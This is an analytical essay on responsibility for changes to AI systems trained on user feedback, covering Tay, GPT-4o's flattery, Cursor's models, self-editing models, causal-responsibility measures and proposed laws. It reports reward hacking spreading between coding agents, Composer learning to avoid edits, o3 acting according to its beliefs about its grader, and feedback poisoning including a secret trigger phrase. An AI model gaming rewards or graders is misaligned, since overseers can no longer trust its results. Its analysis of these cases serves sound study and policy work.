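The researchers again set the goal and the limits. They provided 3,000 practice problems with answers, a report on the model's failures, tools for reading and changing weights, and a ready-made function for the rule above. They limited the number of tests, blocked changes to certain parts of the model, and told the model to submit nothing if no edit helped. The model chose which weights to change, by how much, and whether to submit the result, decisions that neither Tab nor Composer makes.

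Testing was essential because smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion one withdrew its edits after they reduced its accuracy to zero in its own tests. The 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues want every model produced this way to go through safety and performance tests and be confirmed by a person before anyone uses it.

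Their experiment involved no users, but they expect that people could one day tell a model what it does wrong and have it repair itself. Complaints from users, rather than practice problems, would then prompt the changes, but the model would still determine its new weights.

### When the user is another AI agent

So far, the people giving feedback have been separate from the model. That separation weakens when an AI agent uses a product on someone's behalf. For example, an agent might accept or reject a programming tool's suggestions, and the developer might train on those choices. The records would look like customer feedback, but the agent may run on the same model that is being trained.

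Something similar already happens in research and development. In three of their four settings, Williams and colleagues used the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rate the replies of a chatbot they were training from the same weights. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the chatbots and the main reward models that scored them both started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the reward models were then trained on people's judgments. Jackson and colleagues prefer real programmers to simulated ones for training Composer because a simulated user is never quite accurate. They lose some of that advantage if an account belongs to an agent instead of a programmer.

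The running average from the poisoning example shows what could go wrong. Suppose that people's inputs average *m*, and that a share *s* of all inputs comes from agents that copy the system's current value, *x*. If they copy it exactly, the system still settles at *m*, only more slowly, because the agents never pull it in any direction. But if they exaggerate and send *k* times the current value, with *k* greater than 1, the system settles at

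(1 − *s*)*m* / (1 − *sk*),

as long as *sk* is below 1. If people's inputs average 1, half of all inputs come from agents, and the agents exaggerate by 50%, the system ends up at 2, twice what people asked for. If two-thirds of the inputs come from agents, it never settles and keeps rising. A chatbot that flatters people might produce this effect if agents built on it also gave high ratings to flattery.

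Agents could pass on reward hacks as well as preferences. For instance, an agent that has learned to accept any code that passes a test could reward another model for cheating on the test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) treats reward hacks as a strategy that can spread from one coding agent to another, and uses instructions that range from requesting hacks to forbidding them.

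Longer tasks may leave more of the judging to agents. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer now usually gets a user's feedback within an hour, but they expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think the user's feedback will then be clearer, because it will be about a finished result. Any feedback on the steps in between would have to come from software.

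An agent's feedback reflects both its model and the customer, who sets the task and may tell the agent what to accept. To separate the two influences, an investigator would need to know which ratings came from agents, which model each agent was running, and what its customer had told it to do. A developer that doesn't record this can't tell how much of its user feedback came from its own model.

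## Dividing agency among users, developers and the model

The question of who modified an AI system can mean who caused the change, who intended it or who controlled it. The answers often differ. When GPT-4o began to flatter people in April 2025, its users helped to cause the change and OpenAI controlled it, but nobody seems to have intended it. In a feedback-poisoning attack, the attacker causes and intends the change, but the developer controls whether the model trains on the ratings.

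Much of the argument about Tay comes from mixing these questions up. Microsoft and its critics can both be right, because Microsoft was mainly describing what some users intended when it blamed a "coordinated attack", while its critics were mainly talking about what Microsoft could have prevented.

### One rating among 1,400

People usually treat causation as all or nothing: an act either caused an outcome or it didn't. That is too crude for a model trained on a million ratings, where every rating contributed something and hardly any of them mattered alone. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility* for such cases. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on the act. The degree is then

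1 / (*k* + 1).

An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1 if the outcome already depended on the act, and 0 if the act wasn't a cause. The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the winner gets only six votes, each of those six votes was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

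Ratings can work in the same way. Suppose a chatbot starts to open its replies with a compliment, and the developer reinforces this behaviour if at least 701 of 1,400 raters approve. If 1,000 approve, any one of them would decide the outcome only if 299 others switched, leaving exactly 701, so each approver's degree is 1/300. The 400 who disapprove have a degree of 0.

Suppose one attacker ran 350 of the approving accounts. Without them there would have been 650 approvals, too few to reinforce the behaviour, so the attacker's degree is 1. The developer's degree is also 1, because it could have ignored the ratings. The model's degree is 1 too, because users could not have approved of the compliment if the model had not produced it.

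The attacker's degree depends heavily on the margin. An attacker who controls *n* of the 1,000 approving accounts has a degree of 1/(301 − *n*) if *n* is at most 300, and 1 if *n* is larger. With 250 accounts the degree is 1/51, or about 0.02, and 50 more accounts would raise it to 1. An investigator therefore needs the final tally as well as the number of fake accounts.

These degrees don't have to add up to 1. Those of the attacker, the developer and the model alone add up to 3. A degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on one party, and an outcome can depend completely on several parties at once. If it takes two rocks to break a bottle and two people throw one each, both have a degree of 1. The same would be true of the two-stage poisoning described earlier if one person had poisoned the fine-tuning data and another the preference data, and neither attack worked alone.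 A developer therefore can't lower its own degree by showing that an attacker's was 1.

The numbers also depend on how an investigator sets up the problem. The 1/300 figure treats the 1,400 accounts as separate people. If the attacker's 350 accounts count as one party, an ordinary approver's degree rises to 1/53. The attacker's switch is then a single change that leaves 650 approvals, and 51 disapprovers would have to switch to bring the total back to 701. That makes 52 changes instead of 299, although the ordinary approver has done nothing different. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting parties by size, which solves this problem. If the attacker's switch counts as 350 changes, switching 299 ordinary approvers again takes the fewest changes, and the degree returns to 1/300.

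The degree also depends on which outcome is chosen. A user who dictated a particular sentence to Tay has a degree of 1 for that tweet. The same user's degree is much smaller for the broader outcome that Tay posted something offensive that day, because other people were doing the same thing. Microsoft's degree is 1 for both outcomes, since neither would have happened if it had kept Tay offline.

During training, each rating shifts the weights slightly, so an investigator would have to choose a threshold, such as the model preferring a false claim more than half the time. The investigator would then retrain the model without one party's data and see whether it still crossed that threshold. Researchers can afford to do this with small models, but it would be expensive with a large commercial one.

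Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election and someone on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second person could reasonably feel less responsible. Still, in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) adds that people's judgments about causes also depend on what is normal. Running 350 fake accounts is unusual and training on ratings is routine, which may be why the attacker seems more like the cause than the developer does, even though both have a degree of 1.

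A related measure, the *degree of blame*, accounts for what a party knew. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by their probability. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

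A developer's blame may depend more on what it should have known than on what it knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who treats a patient with high blood pressure using a drug that is dangerous for people with that condition, and the patient dies. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. But if the danger is well documented, a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked, and the degree of blame would then be high. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-4o, since researchers had already published warnings about training on thumbs-ups.

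The measure gives an odd result for attackers. Suppose the attacker with 350 accounts thinks it equally likely that 300, 650 or 750 other raters will approve. The attack fails in the first case, decides the outcome in the second and is barely needed in the third, where the attacker's degree of responsibility is 1/51. The attacker's degree of blame is the average over the three cases, (0 + 1 + 1/51) / 3, or about 0.34. Yet the attacker wanted the same result in all three. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions, so we need a different test for intentions.

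### Acting in order to change the model

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, provided that it could find out about the difference. Testing for agency in this way doesn't require knowing anyone's mental states.

In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns this, it will go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe stops the water as well as if someone had designed it to, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

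The same test can show whether someone acted in order to change a model. If the developer announced that ratings no longer affected the weights, and everyone believed it, a person who presses thumbs-up to say thanks for a cover letter would probably keep doing so. A programmer would keep accepting useful suggestions from Tab, because they want the code. Both are agents, but neither was trying to change the model. Some users rate answers to improve a chatbot, and they would have less reason to continue.

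The attacker would stop immediately. If the developer instead reversed the buttons, so that a thumbs-down reinforced an answer, the attacker would start pressing thumbs-down.

The developer would react too, by looking for another way to train the model. Cursor did something similar when it rewrote Composer's reward after the model had learned to avoid edits. But a developer can intend an update without intending everything the model learns from it. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4o on users' ratings, then withdrew the version that flattered users.

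The model is the hardest case. Kenton and colleagues compare most trained models to a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before, so it fails the test for agency. The thermostat and its design process pass the test together, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, a model with frozen weights usually can't adapt to new consequences, but the training process can, because it would produce a different model. By this reasoning, Tab's model is not an agent, but the process that keeps retraining it on programmers' reactions is. Cursor built and runs that process, so calling the process an agent doesn't make the developer any less of one.

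The comparison with a thermostat works less well for language models. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because we can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. We can do the same with a language model. An AI agent told in its instructions that a command now deletes files can stop using it without any change to its weights. The experiment with OpenAI's o3 was a more careful version of this test, and the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about its grader.

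A model can respond to a grader without trying to change its own weights. To show that it was trying to change them, it would have to behave differently if its outputs no longer affected its training. The model that Fan and colleagues allowed to edit its own weights comes closest, because it tested each edit before deciding whether to keep it, but people had told it to improve itself. The smaller model that ruined its own accuracy shows that a model can write its own update without responding sensibly to the effects.

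A model can still be shaped by its influence on users when another program sits between them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Earlier researchers had considered this design safe because the recommender would gain nothing by changing its users. But developers usually build the predictor from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's behaviour. By the test, the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way. Meta's reward model for predicting hearts has much the same structure.

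Applied to the 1,400 ratings, the three questions give these answers.

| Party | Degree of responsibility | What it controls | Did it act in order to change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approver | 1/300 | One rating | Usually not |
| Attacker with 350 accounts | 1 | 350 ratings, if the developer counts them | Yes |
| Developer | 1 | Rewards, filters, release and reversal | Yes, but perhaps not in this way |
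| Model | 1 | Its outputs | No evidence of it in ordinary products |

Kenton and colleagues warn that their test's result depends on what the analyst includes. If an analysis leaves out a decision, the things it directly affected can look like decisions themselves. An account of Tab that omitted Cursor's choice of rewards could therefore make the software seem to have set them. The method can also fail to distinguish agents that share a goal. In an example with a robot helping a human, the method assigned all their decisions to a single agent. The same might happen with a developer and a model that pursues exactly what the developer rewards.

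### Control and the responsibility gap

Someone can cause a change without having much control over it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. A manual can't do this for a learning machine, because the machine's rules "can be changed during the operation of the machine, by the machine itself".

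One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing the executive to miss a meeting and costing a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and errors are unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such failures, and calls this a *responsibility gap*.

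Matthias's phrase "by the machine itself" would make every online update a form of self-modification. But Matthias also writes that the programmer hands part of the control to the environment, which includes the machine's users. On that description, the elevator's passengers also shape its behaviour.

However, as with GPT-4o's flattery, a company doesn't need to predict a particular failure to prevent it. The elevator company couldn't have known that this executive would get stuck, but it could have added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. Matthias partly accepts this point, since the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings. But he denies that knowing a system's average performance is enough, because even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, any one of them can still go wrong. That is true, but a limit on waiting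 times applies to every ride.

Matthias also argues that refusing to use learning machines is unrealistic because modern societies can't do without them. This is more convincing for a program that detects lung cancer where there is no pathologist than for Tay, which met no comparable need when it was on Twitter in March 2016. The cancer program may be worth using despite its unpredictable mistakes.

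In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) reject the focus on knowledge and control altogether. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people, too, have limited insight into their own actions and control over them. We hold one another responsible anyway, so incomplete control alone can't excuse a developer. They accept that AI can make both problems worse.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard goes further and denies that the technology creates any gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a machine's behaviour to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then no responsible party is missing and there is still no gap.

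The second half of the dilemma seems only to rename the problem. An outcome with nobody to blame is what Matthias means by a gap, and someone has still lost money or been hurt. Tigard's defenders could reply with another of Matthias's examples, in which a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars. In that case we blame nobody and share the cost. Accidents with nobody to blame happened long before machine learning, and insisting on a culprit can be a mistake. Matthias worries that such accidents will become much more common.

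Tigard also suggests that some machines could bear some kinds of responsibility. The philosopher Christian List develops this idea by comparing certain AI systems to group agents such as companies. The model would then share the blame, but an ordinary model can't pay compensation or reverse its own update.

Whichever side is right about blame for a surprising result, we can usually find out who ran the update that caused it. The elevator company switched the learning on, and Cursor chose to train Tab on programmers' reactions.

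### Scholars' verdicts on Tay

Tay is a weaker example of the responsibility gap than people tend to assume. Matthias sees no such gap in ordinary programs, because a programmer wrote every line and can check it. If Thomas was right that "repeat after me" was a hand-written rule, much of Tay's worst output came from an ordinary program, and Microsoft could have found the flaw by reading or testing the code.

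Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, studied 1,000 tweets about Tay, each by a different person. Some people put the agency in Tay's users and saw Tay as a victim that reflected the ugliness of humanity. Others put the agency in the technology. They saw Tay as a threat and compared it to films in which machines get out of control.

Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfying. They propose the term *symbiotic agency* for what people and software do together, and describe Tay's outbursts as the product of "multiple intersecting agencies". Their main evidence is the contrast with XiaoIce, which they say ran on similar code but behaved well on Chinese social networks. The two bots' filters may have differed, however, which makes the comparison less convincing.

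A more serious objection is that symbiotic agency makes it hard to say who should have acted differently. If everyone's agency is entangled, Microsoft and the trolls can each blame the other. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you*, argue that responsibility requires agency and rationality, so we can't attribute it directly to a bot. But Neff and Nagy use "agency" to describe what people and tools do when they interact, not to assign blame, and they say that Tay's falls short of full autonomy. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, similarly describes moral agency as a tiny subset of agency. Symbiotic agency can therefore help explain how Tay's tweets came about, but not who had a duty to prevent them.

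Bryson thinks Microsoft should have known better, because the state of the art was already higher, but credits it with taking ownership of its mistake. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) are harsher in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They argue that software which changes in response to the public is always vulnerable to people like Tay's trolls, so its developers should expect them. They also hold that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", because developers can expect failures they haven't thought of even if they can't foresee a particular one.

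Microsoft could object that this standard is impossible to meet. The company had filtered Tay's data, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and it took Tay offline within a day. If unforeseen behaviour is never an excuse, a careful developer seems no better off than a careless one.

Miller and colleagues reply that shutting Tay down was a reaction, and that Microsoft may have acted only because of the public outcry. They think people should have checked Tay's output for at least the first 24 hours. The public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers wouldn't have known whether their tricks had worked.

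Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute. At five seconds per tweet, nine people working at once could have read them all before they appeared. The same approach would fail for Cursor's Tab, because its 400 million requests a day would require about 23,000 reviewers working at once. The developer of a service that size has to rely on the limits it builds into the update pipeline.

Miller and colleagues divide the responsibility among at least the developers, the learning software and the people who train it. The objection from *Tay is you* can be raised against including the software, but including the developers and trainers matches the causal analysis, in which an attacker and a developer can both be decisive.

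### When an attack relieves the developer

In law, an *intervening cause* is an act or event, such as a second party's wrongdoing, that comes between the first party's conduct and the harm. It sometimes relieves the first party of liability, and lawyers then often call it a superseding cause.

Chockler and Halpern take an example from *Causation in the Law* by Hart and Honoré. One person throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest and starts a small fire. Just as it is about to go out, a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré regard only the second person as the cause, because that person's deliberate act turned a dying fire into a disaster. Chockler and Halpern say that the cigarette was not a cause if the second person would have started a fire anyway, but that both acts were causes if the second person acted only because there was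 already a fire.

Someone else's deliberate act doesn't always relieve the first party of liability. Suppose a decorator leaves a customer's house unlocked over lunch and a burglar empties it. The burglar acted freely, but people lock doors to keep burglars out, so a court could hold the decorator liable as well. Courts commonly ask whether the later act was foreseeable, and especially whether it was what the first party should have guarded against.

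A developer often shares responsibility for data poisoning, even when the attacker acts deliberately. Training on ratings from anonymous accounts lets strangers influence the model, and filters and quotas exist partly to keep attackers out. Large developers have had reason to expect such attacks since Tay, and certainly since Microsoft and MITRE published their catalogue of attacks in 2020. The attack would be a poor excuse for a developer that counted ratings from all 350 of one attacker's accounts without looking for duplicates.

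A developer has a better excuse when it has taken reasonable precautions and an attacker has found a new way round them. Ju and colleagues' "gaslight trolls", for example, defeated filters that worked well against cruder attacks. A court might forgive the first developer to suffer such an attack more readily than later ones.

In 2016, XiaoIce's clean record gave Microsoft reason to think trouble was less likely, but Twitter was already notorious for harassment, as several critics quoted by Neff and Nagy pointed out. Lee's apology reflected this uncertainty by both blaming an attack and accepting full responsibility.

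When two wrongdoers are liable for the same harm, the law may make one of them pay for all of it. Under the American doctrine of *joint and several liability*, if two people break a $100 bottle and one has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other. Attackers are often anonymous or unable to pay, so a developer could end up paying for all the harm even if the attacker deserved most of the blame.

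If a court excused the developer, it would be deciding who should pay for the harm, not who changed the weights. The attacker's ratings could affect the weights only through the developer's update pipeline.

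## What proposed bans and existing laws say about who makes a change

Most proposals to ban self-improving AI depend on what the AI system itself does or could do. Existing laws on systems that keep learning depend much less on this and give duties to a company, usually the one that built the system. The company keeps those duties even when users or attackers supply the data behind a change. A chatbot retrained on poisoned ratings could therefore fall outside a ban on self-improvement while its developer is still liable for harm it causes.

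### The Beijing red line

Scientists from China and the West met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of things that AI systems should never do. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a rule that an AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The statement has no legal force, although the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about it, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

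The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. The Beijing rule concerns how systems behave, so it covers an improvement to a system only if the system makes it. A developer that trains a chatbot on users' ratings could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the company is improving the chatbot. But the rule also covers a system that creates new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its own successor would break it even if its own weights never changed.

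The exception for human approval and assistance is harder to apply, because the statement doesn't specify which human. Someone who presses thumbs-up on a cover letter slightly assists the next update, but hasn't approved it and may not know about it. A person who poisons the ratings wants the change and supplies the data for it. If anyone's approval and assistance counts, the attacker meets both conditions and the red line doesn't apply. The signatories can hardly have meant that. Requiring approval from someone answerable for the system, such as the developer or a regulator, makes more sense.

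Even then, it is unclear whether the developer has to approve each version or only the process that produces it. Cursor's staff approved the process that retrains Composer, and that one decision may cover every version. If each version needs explicit approval, somebody has to give it every five hours, probably without time to do more than glance at the test results.

The word "and" means the system needs assistance as well as permission. Read literally, the wording wouldn't let a developer authorise a model to improve itself and then leave it to do so without help. It would still allow Fan and colleagues' experiment, the clearest case so far of a model rewriting itself, because the researchers asked the model to edit its own weights and gave it the tools and practice problems.

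The word "improve" is also a problem. Among Fan and colleagues' models that submitted an edit, the smallest cut its own accuracy to zero, so it modified itself without improving. GPT-4o's April 2025 update did well in A/B tests but made the chatbot more sycophantic, so whether it was an improvement depends on the measure.

IDAIS avoids some of these problems by addressing what a system is able to do, so nobody has to wait for it to improve itself and then work out who was responsible. Although the rule is about the AI system, the statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show that their systems won't cross the line, for example through thorough tests or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that they should show this to their national authorities. It also proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of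 ability at which a model might be close to crossing a line.

### Bills in the US Congress

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a plan in September 2026 for a Human Control Over AI Act. He had not yet introduced the bill, and its wording is publicly known only from a summary he shared with the news channel CNBC. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would prohibit models that recursively self-improve or that alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". It would lift the ban once federal safeguards exist and a new agency has approved the activity.

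If the final text resembles the summary, much of the ban's scope will depend on which items in the list "on their own" applies to. If it applies only to changes in objectives and controls, a model that recursively self-improves is banned however much people help it, and a company couldn't avoid the ban by having an engineer start each round. If it applies to the whole list, an engineer's involvement might be a defence.

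The word "recursively" also narrows the ban. In ordinary use, recursive self-improvement means that each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. Composer's loop repeats, but a version that writes better code isn't therefore better at training Composer, because Cursor's training program does that job. Fan and colleagues' model did edit itself, but it started from the original weights in every session, so its gains didn't build on one another either.

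The second part of the ban depends on what counts as a model's "core objectives." When OpenAI made users' thumbs-ups part of GPT-4o's reward, it changed the training objective, but the model didn't change its objectives on its own. A poisoning attack that teaches a model to obey a secret phrase may not change a core objective, and if it does, an outsider caused the change through the developer's pipeline. As worded in the summary, the ban would cover neither case.

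Other parts of the bill don't depend on who makes a change. The new agency would license the training and deployment of models, audit them and station independent auditors inside every frontier lab. An auditor with access to the update pipeline could object to a badly designed reward without first showing that the model was modifying itself. The criminal penalties apply to employees who disable safeguards, logging or shutdown controls, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. But the agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it might never look at a company like Cursor.

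Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. The bill did not yet have a number at that time.

The main ban is on superintelligence. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, this means a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition doesn't specify who might modify it. If an outsider could bring a model to that level with a little extra training, the developer has built a banned system even if nobody ever does so, and can't shift the blame to outsiders.

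A separate part of the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity of a system to modify its own functions. As in the Beijing statement, a system would be covered if it had such a capacity, even if it never used it.

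The clause could cover a great deal, depending on what counts as the "system." Tab's model only suggests edits, and a separate program changes its weights, so the model alone can't modify anything. But the model and its update pipeline together modify Tab's functions every couple of hours. ChatGPT and the background process that writes its memories also modify ChatGPT's functions, if a memory counts as a change in function. A court that counted only the weights as the system would exempt nearly every commercial product, while one that counted the whole service might extend the ban to a phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary, unless another part of the bill limits the clause to advanced AI. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

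The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office says a company that breaks the prohibitions could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The new federal agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including after release, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It could therefore act on a dangerous capability that a model had learned from its users.

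A third bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would gather information without banning anything. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in 2026. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from Whitesides's office, quotes him as wanting to make sure that "we understand who is actually training and improving these models".

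Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would track how far AI systems research and develop later models by themselves. Evaluators could ask a developer that has a testing agreement with the government for its estimates of how much work it completes without human review, and for the methods behind those estimates.

This treats independence from people as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no test. In SEAL, the model wrote its training notes, and people supplied the passages, questions and answers. An estimate of unreviewed work could reflect that division, but a ban would have to either cover SEAL or exempt it. The bill is about AI systems doing AI research, though, so a company that automatically retrains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings might report that no AI did any research, even if no person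 had reviewed any of the updates.

### Limits on computing power

A ban that limits training itself can avoid the question of who makes a change. Under a draft international agreement published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting research they consider dangerous. People could still use today's AI applications. Inspectors would count the calculations used in training, so no government would have to decide whether a model had improved itself.

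A closely related draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and *post-training* runs (further training of an existing model) of more than 10²³. Developers would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before starting it, and runs below 10²² would need no approval.

How these limits would affect online updates depends on what counts as one run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a developer updates a model with 100 billion weights every five hours, using 5 billion tokens each time. One update takes

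6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10²¹ operations,

which is below the reporting threshold. If each update is a separate run, the developer can continue indefinitely without telling anyone. If the updates to one model count together, the fourth one takes the total to 1.2 × 10²², and the developer should have filed a report within the first day. The 34th takes it past 10²³, the limit for post-training, after about a week.

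Reporting would also be awkward. Under the draft treaty, a developer can treat a reported run as approved if inspectors don't respond within 30 days, but a five-hour loop would repeat 144 times in that period. The draft does let inspectors approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and existing laws also use advance approval.

A limit on computing power applies equally to attackers, users and developers. Two hundred poisoned ratings add almost nothing to the number of operations, so an attack neither triggers the limit nor excuses a developer who exceeds it. But computing power is a poor guide to self-modification. Testing the best edit in Fan and colleagues' experiment took some computing power, but making it took hardly any, because the model only had to add 0.5 to some of its weights. A treaty of this kind could cover such an experiment only through its restrictions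 on research.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes systems that may adapt after deployment in its definition of an AI system. The recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the law) describe this as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The Act doesn't ban such learning. It places most of the duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

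The strictest relevant rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. If the system later undergoes a *substantial modification*, it needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

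That definition covers a change to the system regardless of who made it. Suppose a screening program learns from recruiters' choices and, after six months, starts marking down applicants with career breaks. Nobody at the provider wanted this, and the recruiters were only choosing candidates. The change is still a substantial modification if it puts the program in breach of the Act's requirements and was not part of the original plan.

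Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider of the screening program might specify weekly retraining on recruiters' decisions and a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. An update within those limits needs no new assessment. The provider can't know in advance what the program will learn from recruiters, so in practice the provider has to describe the process and set limits on the results.

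The provider has two further duties concerning what outsiders can do to such a system. It must reduce the risk of what the Act calls *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the program never shortlists people with career breaks, recruiters can't choose them, and the next round of training data will seem to confirm that they are unsuitable. The provider must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

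The poisoning rule is part of a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It probably covers users who poison a model by dishonestly pressing an ordinary thumbs-up button, because the Act separately lists attempts to manipulate training data among the attacks that providers must deal with. A provider might argue that these users are authorised because they are allowed to press the button, but that permission doesn't extend to corrupting the model.

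Under the Act, an outsider can become responsible mainly by taking over a system. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that status for the modified version. The rule extends to any "third-party", but it makes more sense for a business that changes a finished product and puts it to use, since such a business can carry out an assessment and keep records. Read very literally, the rule could also make a poisoner the provider and release the developer from its duties, which would defeat the purpose of requiring developers to guard against poisoning.

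Chatbots and coding assistants are usually not high-risk systems, so these rules would not have applied to Tay or GPT-4o's flattery. Separate duties for the providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under a rough test in guidelines that the European Commission published a month earlier, a company that alters another company's model becomes the provider of the altered model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Users never become providers under that test, however much their ratings change the model, because they don't run the training.

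The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on the articles about feedback loops and poisoning should check which date applies to the system.

### Permission to learn within a plan

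US law makes a similar exception for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan should have three parts: a description of each planned modification, an explanation of how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The second part covers the training data, the retraining method, the tests that an update must pass and the procedure for installing it. The plan also has to state whether software or people will put the changes into effect, and whether every device will get the same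 update or each hospital will get its own.

A monitor that warns of heart trouble might learn from the alarms that nurses dismiss. The nurses' reactions would affect its weights, but the FDA regulates the manufacturer. If the plan allows updates that reduce false alarms while still catching 95% of real emergencies, an update that catches 93% is outside the plan. The manufacturer can't justify releasing it by saying that the nurses' dismissals caused the change. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 lists data poisoning among the threats that manufacturers should consider.

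Colorado's 2024 AI law contains a third version of the exception. It defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change to an AI system that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The definition excludes changes that result from a high-risk system's continued learning, if those changes were determined in advance and appear in the technical documentation.

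| Rule | Who determines the changes in advance | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider | At the first conformity assessment |
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer, with the FDA's approval | When it seeks permission to sell the device |
| Colorado's 2024 law | The company using the system, or its contractor | At its first impact assessment |

Only the FDA's version always requires a public authority to agree to the plan. Under the EU Act, many providers of high-risk systems can carry out the assessment themselves. Colorado relies on the *deployer*, the business that uses the system, but the deployer may know less than the developer about how the model learns.

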